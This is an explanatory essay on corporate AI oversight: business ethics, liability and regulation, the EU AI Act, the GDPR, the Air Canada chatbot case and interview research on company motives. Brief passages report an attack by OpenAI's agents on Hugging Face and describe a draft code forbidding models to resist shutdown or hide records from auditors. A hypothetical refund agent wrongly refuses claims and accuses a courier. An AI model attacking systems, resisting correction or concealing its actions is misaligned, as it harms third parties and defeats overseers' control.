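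*Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues, by contrast, that it is a mistake to treat companies as moral agents, and that this mistake explains why campaigns for corporate responsibility achieve so little. On this view, reformers would do better to treat corporate responsibility as a political goal than to appeal to companies' consciences.

The philosophers' dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. If Danley is right, "the retailer's ethical commitment" is shorthand for the commitment of people with enough power to act on it. Either way, the courier's protection depends on whether the company's procedures apply that commitment in daily work, and whether it lasts after those people leave.

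### How values become structure

Managers can easily rewrite a company's published statement of values. A purpose written into the company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, lasts longer. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, changing the charter generally requires a vote of both the board and the shareholders.

Delaware also lets a company become a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance the owners' financial interests against a public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Two providers, Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company, have this status. If the retailer adopted it, directors who paid for checks on refusals could cite this duty to shareholders who complained about the cost. The courier would gain much less, because only shareholders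 can sue to enforce the duty, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Since 2020, a company has needed the votes of only an ordinary majority of its shares to give up the status.

A review board is closer to the system itself. In US medical research, federal rules require an institutional review board to examine studies on human subjects, and university officials may not approve a study the board has rejected. A retailer could voluntarily give a board the same veto over its AI agents. The veto would mean little if the head of sales appointed the members or the chief executive could overrule them. It would also have to cover changes after launch, since an update can alter how a system behaves, as DPD said happened with its chatbot.

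Employees are often the first to see that something is wrong, so a company that wants to know about its errors has to protect those who speak up. In Toyota's car factories, a worker who spots a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time. The retailer's equivalent is a reviewer who is allowed to suspend the refund agent, even on the busiest Friday of the year. She will sometimes be wrong, and if a false alarm would damage her career, she will wait until she is almost certain. By then the agent may have refused refunds to hundreds more people.

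Smaller decisions can also reflect a company's values. A retailer that pays its reviewers by the number of cases they close shows them that volume matters, regardless of what is in its charter. A retailer that cares about third parties might give those people an address for complaints.

All of these structures share a weakness, because the company that set them up can usually abolish them. Some companies have disbanded ethics teams they once advertised. A company worried only about its image can also set up the same structures, so a review board is better evidence of ethical commitment once it has stopped something profitable.

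### Friedman's objection and the stakeholder reply

In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman argued that managers should not spend a company's money on their own ethics, because they are employees of the owners. A manager who gives up profit for a social cause is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to spend the proceeds, although nobody elected him. He may also not know how to solve the problem. Owners who care about the cause can support it with their own money. Friedman also took a side in the dispute about corporate agency, writing that "only people can have responsibilities."

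Suppose the retailer's agent refuses 200 refund requests a day and 10 of those refusals are wrong, at an average of $40 each. One employee, paid $200 a day, could check all 200. Over a year, the checks would cost the owners $73,000 in wages and $146,000 in refunds. On a simple reading of Friedman, a manager who expects no bad publicity or legal trouble should not spend the $219,000.

That reading is too simple. Friedman wanted managers to make money while "conforming to the basic rules of the society", which for him included ethical custom, and he ruled out deception and fraud. The $146,000 belongs to customers under the retailer's own returns policy. A company that suspects such mistakes and chooses not to look comes close to fraud, even though an honest mistake is not fraud. The disagreement is over the $73,000 in wages, which is half as much.

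The courier is a harder case for Friedman's view, because the retailer has promised him nothing. R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management* (1984) popularised the term "stakeholder" for anyone who can affect, or is affected by, a company's pursuit of its objectives, which clearly includes the courier. Many stakeholder theorists hold that managers owe such people consideration for their own sake, not only when it helps profits. They can add that checking an accusation isn't charity, since the retailer's own agent makes it. Friedman would probably resist this last point, because he objected to a company reducing pollution by more than the law or its own interest requires, even though pollution is also harm that the company causes.

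In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept Friedman's premise that managers work for the owners, but argue that owners care about more than money and that a company can often prevent harm more cheaply than its owners can undo it. A shareholder can give her dividend to a charity, but she can't use it to clear the name of a courier she has never heard of. If most owners would rather pay for oversight, a manager who orders it is doing what they want. This argument works only if the manager knows what the owners want, which is difficult when funds that invest for millions of people hold most of the shares.

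Friedman's side can still reasonably object, as Michael Jensen (2001) did in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, that a manager who must serve every stakeholder can justify almost any decision. The retailer's manager could drop the checks and say that the savings protect jobs or keep prices low for poorer customers. Stakeholder theory offers no agreed way to weigh those interests against the courier's. A specific commitment, such as "no accusation without a human check", avoids much of this problem because anyone inside the company can tell whether managers have kept it.

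### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the MAI models it builds and invited comments for six weeks. The code's central aim is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). Microsoft wrote the code as a provider, so it is evidence of what a company will commit its models to, not of how a retailer oversees its refund agent.

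The draft ranks the code first, operators' policies second and users' preferences third. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes what this ranking means for a company that builds on the models. A model must not resist correction or shutdown, or hide records of its actions from human auditors. When it works alone, it needs an agreed stopping point and may not continue past it without new permission. If it can complete a task only by seriously violating the code, it must fail the task. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that any agents a model delegates work to must observe limits at least as strict.

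These rules would make the retailer's oversight easier but would not replace it. A model that accepts every order to stop is no safer if nobody at the retailer is watching it. Under the draft, operators take responsibility for using the models appropriately. Microsoft's *AI code of conduct*, a separate set of rules for customers of its AI services, forbids using them "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". That covers the courier but is so broad that it gives a retailer little idea of which checks to run.

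Microsoft's ethical motives are hard to separate from its commercial ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face "a warning shot". But the code had been in preparation for five or six months, so the work began before the attack. In November 2025, Suleyman told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". A month later he pledged to stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). The consistency of his position suggests some conviction, but the position also suits a company that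 sells to businesses, which have their own reasons to want software they can control.

Microsoft could lose customers if its model abandons tasks, so enforcing the rule about failing would be a fairly costly sign of commitment. In September, Microsoft had not yet enforced it. Hennis notes that the company was not using the draft to train its models and planned to apply a revised version from 2027. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so its promises don't apply when a retailer buys one of those through Microsoft.

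In an older policy paper, Microsoft described accountability as the bedrock of the six ethical principles for AI it adopted in 2018, but added that guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone".

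## The case for law and regulation

Supporters of regulation go further than Microsoft and argue that companies will seldom pay for oversight that mainly protects outsiders unless the law compels them to. In the earlier example, checking every refusal costs the retailer $73,000 a year in wages. A rival that skips the checks can sell the same shoes for less, and the people the checks protect rarely reward the retailer that does them. If the law requires both retailers to check, neither loses business to the other by doing so. A legal duty also stays in force when a founder sells her company. Because voters elect legislators, a law also avoids Friedman's complaint that nobody elected the manager.

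The law can make companies take care in two ways. Liability makes a company pay after it has caused harm. Safety regulation requires precautions in advance and can punish a company for failing to take them even if nobody has been harmed.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each method costs to run. The paper, published in a law journal in 1984, remains the standard comparison.

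Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which helps when the company knows more about the risk than any official does. A retailer, for example, knows what its AI refund agent can do, how much its reviewers cost and which refusals customers dispute. However, an authority that collects incident reports from hundreds of companies may learn of a rare failure before most of them experience it.

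Liability works badly when victims don't sue. A customer who loses $40 will not hire a lawyer, and the courier can't sue over an accusation he never hears about. In the earlier example, the agent wrongly withholds $146,000 a year. If customers recover 1% of that through a tribunal, the retailer pays back $1,460 and keeps $144,540. Class actions, in which many people with the same complaint sue together, can recover some of the rest, but someone has to discover the pattern first.

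People harmed by AI also have difficulty proving their claims, because the operator holds the logs. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for them to obtain evidence and prove their claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Liability is generally cheaper to run than regulation, because courts and lawyers get involved only when someone complains of harm. Regulated companies keep records, and officials inspect them, even in years when nothing goes wrong. Liability's advantage shrinks when harm is common, since a single rule may cost less than thousands of separate disputes.

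Shavell concluded that societies choose fairly sensibly between liability and regulation, leaving most everyday accidents to liability and regulating serious hazards to health or the environment. AI systems don't fit neatly into either category, because one company may use the same model to answer questions about shoe sizes and to rank job applicants.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that combining liability and regulation is generally better than relying on one. The regulator doesn't know each company's risk, so a single standard is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability alone is too weak because some companies escape suit or cannot pay. With both, a regulator can set a modest minimum and rely on the threat of lawsuits to push the riskiest companies beyond it. For instance, a rule might require every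 retailer to check 5% of refusals. A retailer whose agent makes many errors might then check 20% to avoid being sued.

### When a company cannot pay

A court can order a company to pay more than it owns, but it can't collect the difference. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause chooses its precautions as if the harm were no larger than its assets.

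Suppose a small company uses an AI system to help control a regional electricity supply. The system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing €10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is €1 million a year. A safeguard costing €200,000 a year would remove the risk. Buying it would leave society €800,000 a year better off on average.

The company has assets of €500 million, so that is the most it can lose. Its expected loss is 1/10,000 × €500 million, or €50,000 a year. A company that cares only about money won't spend €200,000 to avoid losing €50,000. More generally, it buys a safeguard that removes the risk only if

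*c* < *q* × min(*H*, *A*)

where *c* is the yearly cost of the safeguard, *q* the yearly chance of an accident, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets. In this example it would need more than €2 billion in assets before the safeguard was worth buying. Raising damages wouldn't help, because the company already expects to lose everything.

The legal standard matters too. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell showed that inability to pay is a smaller problem under negligence, because a company that takes proper care is not liable.

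Suppose a richer company, with €3 billion in assets, can buy a €200,000 safeguard that halves the risk instead of removing it. Without the safeguard, the company expects to lose €300,000 a year. Under strict liability, the safeguard saves only half of that, €150,000, so the company doesn't buy it. Under negligence law, if a court would regard the safeguard as proper care, it saves the company the whole €300,000, so the company buys it. The company with €500 million still refuses under either rule.

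Insurance may not solve the problem, because Shavell found that companies with few assets have less reason to buy it. At a fair price, full cover would cost the electricity company €1 million a year, including €950,000 for losses it would never have to bear itself. Even if it bought cover, the insurer would need to know how careful the company was. Shavell gives the example of an insurer that cannot tell how well a utility trains its nuclear plant operators. An insurer would have similar trouble judging whether the people who supervise an AI system are paying attention.

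Regulators can require the safeguard directly, or bar companies without enough assets or insurance from running such a system. Either measure takes effect before an accident, while the company still has money to lose. In the case of the refund agent, the retailer could easily repay every customer it has wronged, and liability fails instead because so few of them claim.

### Air Canada's chatbot

At least one company has already been held liable for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. According to the site's chatbot, bereaved travellers could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. This was wrong, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow the discount after travel.

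Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the discount within a week. In February 2023, after a long exchange of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't grant the discount. Moffatt took the claim to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia without a lawyer.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also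 saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision is useful to anyone harmed by an AI agent, because the tribunal rejected the idea that an operator can blame its software. The tribunal also applied the ordinary duty of reasonable care to a new technology. But the decision gives other operators little guidance on oversight. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, without explaining whether testing the chatbot before launch or reading a sample of its answers would have been enough. Its decisions also don't bind other courts.

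Moffatt was also unusually well prepared, with a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and the patience to pursue the claim for over a year. C$812 is trivial for an airline. Other passengers who received the same answer may have accepted the refusal, and those who never asked for the discount had no refusal to contest.

### What the EU AI Act requires of operators

The AI Act is meant to prevent such failures, but its oversight rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text, reprinted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists eight areas in which specified uses count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such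 as lifts, can also be high-risk.

The refund agent falls outside these areas. The Act does cover systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, such as the same retailer's recruitment software, and systems that monitor and evaluate people at work. It would therefore give the courier some protection from software his own delivery firm used to rate him, but not from the retailer's agent that reports him as a thief.

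The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the provider must make possible for oversight, and its *Article 26* sets out what the operator must do. The table shows how the main duties fit together and includes one entry on logging from elsewhere in the Act.

| Part of oversight | What the provider must build | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Let overseers grasp the system's abilities and limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output | Choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
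| Over-reliance | Enable overseers to stay aware that people tend to trust a machine too much | No separate duty, beyond training and supporting the overseers |
| Overruling | Let overseers ignore, override or reverse an output | Give overseers the authority to do so |
| Stopping | Include a stop button or similar means of halting safely | Suspend use if there is reason to think the system may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authority |
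| Records | Make the system log events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Suppose the retailer uses an AI system to rank 4,000 applicants for warehouse jobs. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and, as far as it controls the data, make sure they are relevant and representative. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system. If it later uses AI to assess the people it hires, it must first inform them and their representatives. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities.

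If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the EU AI Act generally bars the operator from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

Chapter XII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €60 million. For smaller companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower, so a company with a turnover of €20 million could face a fine of up to €600,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider what precautions the company had taken and whether the company itself reported the breach.

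A fine for a missing safeguard can work where damages fail, because it doesn't depend on an accident. Suppose the electricity company's €200,000 safeguard is compulsory and the fine for leaving it out is €15 million. The company buys the safeguard if the yearly chance of being caught exceeds about 1.3%. If the company's turnover limits the fine to €600,000, the chance of being caught has to exceed 33%. The lower maximum weakens the deterrent for small companies, which are often the least able to pay for the harm they cause. Authorities can compensate for this if they have the power to order a company to stop using a dangerous system.

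### The delay to December 2027

These duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight listed areas. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation gives two main reasons: the technical standards that would explain how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

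Some systems may remain exempt from the duties for much longer. If a provider has lawfully sold or supplied one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act doesn't apply to that type and model, including units sold later, until its design changes significantly. A retailer could buy recruitment software in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the same model was on the market in November 2027 and hasn't changed significantly in design. Frequent updates will probably end the exemption for many AI products, but providers now have a reason to avoid describing an update as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

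Some parts of the Act already apply to operators. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that enforcement of the prohibitions, the transparency rules and the AI literacy duty began in August 2026. The literacy duty covers every company that uses AI at work, including the retailer with its refund agent. The July amendments weakened this duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

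### Whether the rules are too vague or too slow

Critics object that Article 26 leaves an operator unsure what counts as enough oversight. A recruiter who has to review 4,000 ranked applicants in a 40-hour week has 36 seconds for each. She may be well trained and have full authority to overrule the system, but Article 26 sets no numerical threshold for judging whether the arrangement is lawful. It also leaves the operator free to organise its own staff and resources.

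A precise rule can be easy to check but also easy to satisfy without real oversight. If a law required two minutes for each applicant, a recruiter could comply by leaving each file open on her screen without reading it. A general duty lets an authority ask whether 36 seconds was enough for the decisions this recruiter had to make. Courts have long applied equally general duties, including the duty of reasonable care in Moffatt's case. Technical standards can add detail for particular uses, but they are late, so the objection that the law is vague is stronger for now.

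A more specific weakness concerns automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. It finds that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it contribute to the bias. In the example, the retailer decides how many applicants the recruiter reviews, so a warning from the provider on her screen won't give her more time.

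The other common objection is that legislation cannot keep up with AI. Article 14 partly avoids this problem because it describes what a person must be able to do, such as interpret an output or halt the system, without naming any technology. The same words can apply to a scoring program from 2021 and an AI agent from 2026. The Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs changing.

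The Commission can add uses within the eight areas without a new statute, but adding a new area requires ordinary legislation. Covering agents that handle customer refunds would probably mean adding one, so even if these agents caused widespread harm, it might be years before a binding oversight rule applied to the retailer.

### The right to a human decision

European data-protection law applies more widely than the high-risk rules and has been in force for longer. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a computer makes alone. The right covers only decisions that use personal data and have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online loan.

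A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 22 gives companies a reason to put a person into the process, because it doesn't cover decisions that a person genuinely makes. This could encourage nominal oversight. European data-protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that the review must be more than a token gesture and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

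In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a bank relies on heavily in deciding whether to lend. The German agency SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. Under that reading, two companies could have avoided Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting the work between them.

A wrongly refused $40 refund probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The accusation against the courier might be significant enough if his employer suspends couriers more or less automatically when the retailer's agent reports them. A court could then apply the reasoning in SCHUFA to the agent's report, although a credit score differs from an accusation in several ways. The courier would still have to learn of the report before he could contest it.

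Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies automate significant decisions more freely, but sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about any significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as automated if no person had meaningful involvement in it.

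The British data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for how their AI agents use personal data. The tribunal gave Air Canada a similar answer.

### Financial regulators in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial companies treat customers, explained in 2024 how its existing rules applied to AI. One set of these rules makes named senior managers accountable for particular parts of a company. If a bank's AI agent mistreats customers, the regulator can ask the responsible manager what reasonable steps they took to prevent it, and can fine them personally. A personal fine also reduces Shavell's problem of inability to pay, because a manager has savings and a career to lose even if the company is nearly bankrupt.

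The regulator's Consumer Duty, which took effect in 2023, also requires financial companies to monitor the results their customers receive and to check whether some groups fare worse than others. If a bank's agent refused twice as many requests from people who write English badly, the bank would have to look for that pattern. The retailer has no such duty, although its agent might make the same error.

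The rules for computer trading are the most specific. Since January 2018, EU rules, which Britain kept after leaving the bloc, have required companies that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of a relevant event. Regulators could write such precise rules because trading companies had used these systems for years, and everyone involved knew how a runaway program behaves. Rules this precise will be harder to write for AI agents that do many different jobs.

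### Colorado and the cost of compliance

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive AI law, but it repealed the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

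Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about people. Such decisions include hiring, promotion and pay, according to Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite*. Operators' main duties, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*, are to give notice before using such a tool, keep records for three years and provide a plain-language explanation. People also gain the right to correct wrong information and to have a person meaningfully review the decision.

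Colorado removed two duties that would have made companies look for harm themselves. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that operators no longer have an affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says the new law also drops compulsory impact assessments. The change matters most for harm that appears only as a pattern across many decisions, because the explanation given to a single applicant will not reveal it.

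Cost was a main argument for the change. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between people who wanted stronger consumer protection and others who feared significant costs for companies. Many in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. The EU gave a similar reason for its delay, saying that compliance had turned out to be more burdensome than expected.

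The objection is strong when a rule costs more than the harm it prevents, or when paperwork takes reviewers' time away from cases. A ten-person company may need the same legal advice as a bank but has far fewer decisions over which to spread the fee. This is a good reason to limit strict duties to serious uses and simplify them for small companies, as the EU has partly done.

The burden of the EU's rules is a weaker argument against compulsory oversight in general than against those particular rules. Without a rule, an electricity company can save money by leaving out a safeguard, while the people who depend on its electricity bear most of the risk. Part of the EU's burden came from late standards, and finishing them would reduce it without weakening companies' duties.

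Other recent state laws apply instead to large developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are due to take effect at the start of 2027. These laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028. A retailer that installs an agent built on one of these developers' models has no duties under these laws, and can still let the agent refuse refunds without human review.

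## What companies say makes them act

A retailer that no oversight law covers may still pay people to check its AI refund agent. Since about 2019, researchers have interviewed engineers, managers and auditors about what leads companies to use AI responsibly. Other researchers have counted the AI risks that companies describe to investors.

Most of this research concerns "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, of which oversight is only one part. A company may test its recruitment software for bias because it fears a lawsuit, yet see no such danger in leaving an AI agent that issues refunds unmonitored. Findings about responsible AI therefore apply to oversight only approximately.

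### Fear of bad press

*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people from 13 companies, held between July and September 2023. All of them knew how a company set its priorities for responsible AI, or helped to set them. Ten were scientists or engineers, two worked on products and four were managers or executives. Their industries included finance, healthcare, manufacturing and online retail, so many of the companies were probably operators at least in part.

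Every participant named fear of bad press as a major motive. Six said it helped to have a list of other companies' public failures ready, and one said "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies." An employee who wanted the retailer to check its agent's answers could show the finance director the story of DPD's swearing chatbot, but she would have no such story to use on the courier's behalf.

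The hope of good press had little influence. The one notable exception was an organisation that had won a public ethics award and wanted to live up to it. Thirteen participants mentioned customers, and one who worked at a bank said that people would trust the bank less if it damaged its brand. In Klein and Leffler's model, the premium that a trusted company earns is the same money it stands to lose if customers take their trade elsewhere. Managers seem to notice that money mainly when it is at risk. Stock-market data are better evidence than interviews of whether bad press costs a company that much.

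Fear of bad press can also discourage visible efforts. One participant, from a social media company, said the company worked on responsible AI but was too scared to discuss this publicly or do anything that outsiders might notice and criticise. This is only one case, but if such fear is common, it may discourage some useful measures, such as giving third parties a public address for complaints.

The interviews could understate ethical commitment, because Wang and colleagues asked what had persuaded companies, and many of the participants had done the persuading. An argument that persuades a manager need not be the advocate's own reason. The retailer's head of customer service may believe that refused customers deserve a fair hearing, but talk about newspaper coverage because that is what the finance director listens to. The finance director may also have already wanted to help those customers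 and been glad of a business reason to do so.

### Fear of fines

Nearly all of Wang and colleagues' participants also named legal compliance, and one spoke of liabilities in the billions of dollars. Another participant's company feared lawsuits partly because of the publicity. The participant pointed out that even a weak lawsuit can hurt a company if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents and embarrassing facts may come out.

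Five participants said that legal pressure, real or imagined, could also hinder oversight. Some laws restrict the collection or use of sensitive data, such as a person's gender, that a company may need in order to check whether its system treats people unequally. One participant thought that extra rules for low-risk uses would add work and achieve little.

Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, interviewed 34 AI ethics auditors in seven countries between April and August 2022. These auditors review a company's AI systems or how it manages them, either as employees or as outside consultants. The researchers collected 324 statements about why companies wanted audits. Regulation came up in 104 (32%) and reputation in 69 (21%).

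Outside auditors see many clients, so they have a broader view than a single employee does. But 18 of the 23 organisations in the study sold their services to others, and people who sell audits benefit if companies expect strict regulation. Auditors also hear only from companies that are at least considering an audit, which probably leaves out those that don't care about their AI's mistakes.

Clients who worried about their reputation often acted late. One auditor described starting work after "significant public backlash or outrage" over a risk that had become known. Almost all the auditors' final reports were for readers inside the company. A company that wanted credit for its audit would have published the result, so the internal reports fit Wang and colleagues' finding that praise is a weak motive.

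Regulation influenced both whether companies hired auditors and what the auditors examined. Auditors focused on bias, privacy and whether people could understand a system's outputs, matching regulators' emphasis on technical risks. The retailer could pass such an audit without learning whether its reviewers notice wrong refusals. Auditors also rarely spoke to the public or vulnerable groups, so they would probably never hear from the courier.

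*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a more recent interview study about data quality in machine learning, also found that most practitioners named audits, legal obligations and fines as their reasons for taking care. The researchers had chosen people with some compliance experience, which makes that answer less surprising. One participant from a small company said that "if we get big fines, we are likely to be bankrupt".

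This is consistent with Shavell's finding about companies that cannot pay for all the harm they cause, because a fine just large enough to bankrupt a company still has its full effect.

### Laws that do not apply yet

Companies sometimes respond to a law years before it binds them. The AI Act was still a proposal when Schiff and colleagues interviewed auditors, yet the auditors mentioned it far more often than any other regulatory development. Wang and colleagues heard that some companies did more than the law required to be ready for stricter rules, while others hoped to show legislators that stricter rules were unnecessary. One participant saw a reason to hold back, because a future law might conflict with what the company had already built.

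The largest body of evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 161 studies of people who work with AI in companies. Many of these studies found that the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies, set aside money and create specialist jobs. If so, a law can improve oversight before any authority imposes a fine.

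Other evidence suggests a weaker effect. One auditor in Schiff and colleagues' study expected that companies "will not feel the heat for several years". Another said that companies talked about AI ethics without giving it a budget, and blamed the lack of well-defined regulation. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey on readiness for the AI Act, found that organisations still put little effort into checking their legal obligations, although respondents expected this effort to increase substantially once the Act applied in full. The EU's decision to postpone the main duties to December 2027 gives such organisations a reason to wait longer.

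Laws that have been in force for years seem to have a clearer effect. Many practitioners in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* described the GDPR as a routine part of their work, but far from all knew the AI Act. Deng and colleagues found four studies that compared how practitioners ranked concerns such as fairness, safety and transparency. Privacy came first in all four, which the reviewers connect with existing privacy law. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on people explaining their own motives, but practitioners might have cared most about privacy even without these laws.

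### Ethical reasons

Nine of Wang and colleagues' 16 participants said that responsible AI depended partly on individuals who were "good", thought the work was right or wanted others to see them as good. One participant often succeeded by appealing to colleagues' morals. Another participant's chief executive came back inspired from an academic conference on fairness in AI.

These accounts support the claim that ethical commitment can get oversight started. But one person's wishes were enough only where that person had sufficient authority, the company was very hierarchical, or the company was small and its leaders agreed. An employee with the same beliefs but no authority had to find another argument. Good intentions could also cause trouble, as when someone measured fairness by a definition the company had already rejected.

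Some insiders doubted that ethics mattered much. A participant from the finance industry thought no company would care much about responsible AI "until it starts hurting their wallets."

Seppälä (2021), in *Implementing Ethical AI*, came to a milder version of this view after interviewing experts at 12 organisations. The organisations had adopted many of the practices that ethical guidelines recommend, but legal requirements, outside pressure, customer trust and risk management influenced them more than ethics did. The study is a master's thesis based on 13 interviews and predates today's AI agents, but it covers organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it.

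Interviewers may also separate ethical and practical reasons too sharply. An auditor in Spain told Schiff and colleagues that every client he had audited believed that AI had to be ethical and was also concerned about its own brand. Another, in Singapore, said that companies might begin because they feared the media or regulators and then discover that their models weren't good enough to use. That would give them an operational reason to continue.

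### Why the work still loses out

A company can have several motives for overseeing AI and still put other goals first. In over 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners reported that their companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Teams had too few people and too little time, and managers resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups found it especially hard to find time and staff for responsible AI. This fits EY's finding that many large US companies have bypassed governance to meet a deadline.

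Ten of Wang and colleagues' participants said that responsible AI came second to a useful product and financial success, and five said that more resources were available for it when business was good. Practitioners who say that fear of bad press moves their company may therefore be remembering the times when that fear outweighed commercial goals, and it isn't clear from the interviews how often it failed to.

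Deng and colleagues identified four ways in which practitioners hoped to win more support from their teams or leaders:

- reduce the effort that responsible AI takes;
- stress long-term profit and the company's reputation;
- point to demand from customers and users;
- cite existing or expected regulation.

This list does not include an appeal to conscience. The omission may reflect what executives care about, or only what employees dare to say to them. Practitioners in many of the studies warned that arguments based on profit tend to produce superficial changes.

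Reducing the effort of oversight can decide whether a company does it, although it is not a motive. In the formula *S* < *p* × *V* + *M*, cheaper oversight lowers *S*, the saving from dropping it, so a weaker motive is enough to keep it. Suppose better software cut the cost of checking the retailer's refusals from $73,000 a year to $20,000. A manager who cared only mildly about wrongly refused customers might then agree to the checks.

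Making responsible AI easy to accept can also weaken it. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study, from a manufacturing company, said their team tried to be "a steering wheel" and not a gate, because coworkers would otherwise ignore it. That approach is sensible for improving a product, but someone must also be able to stop an agent that is refusing valid claims.

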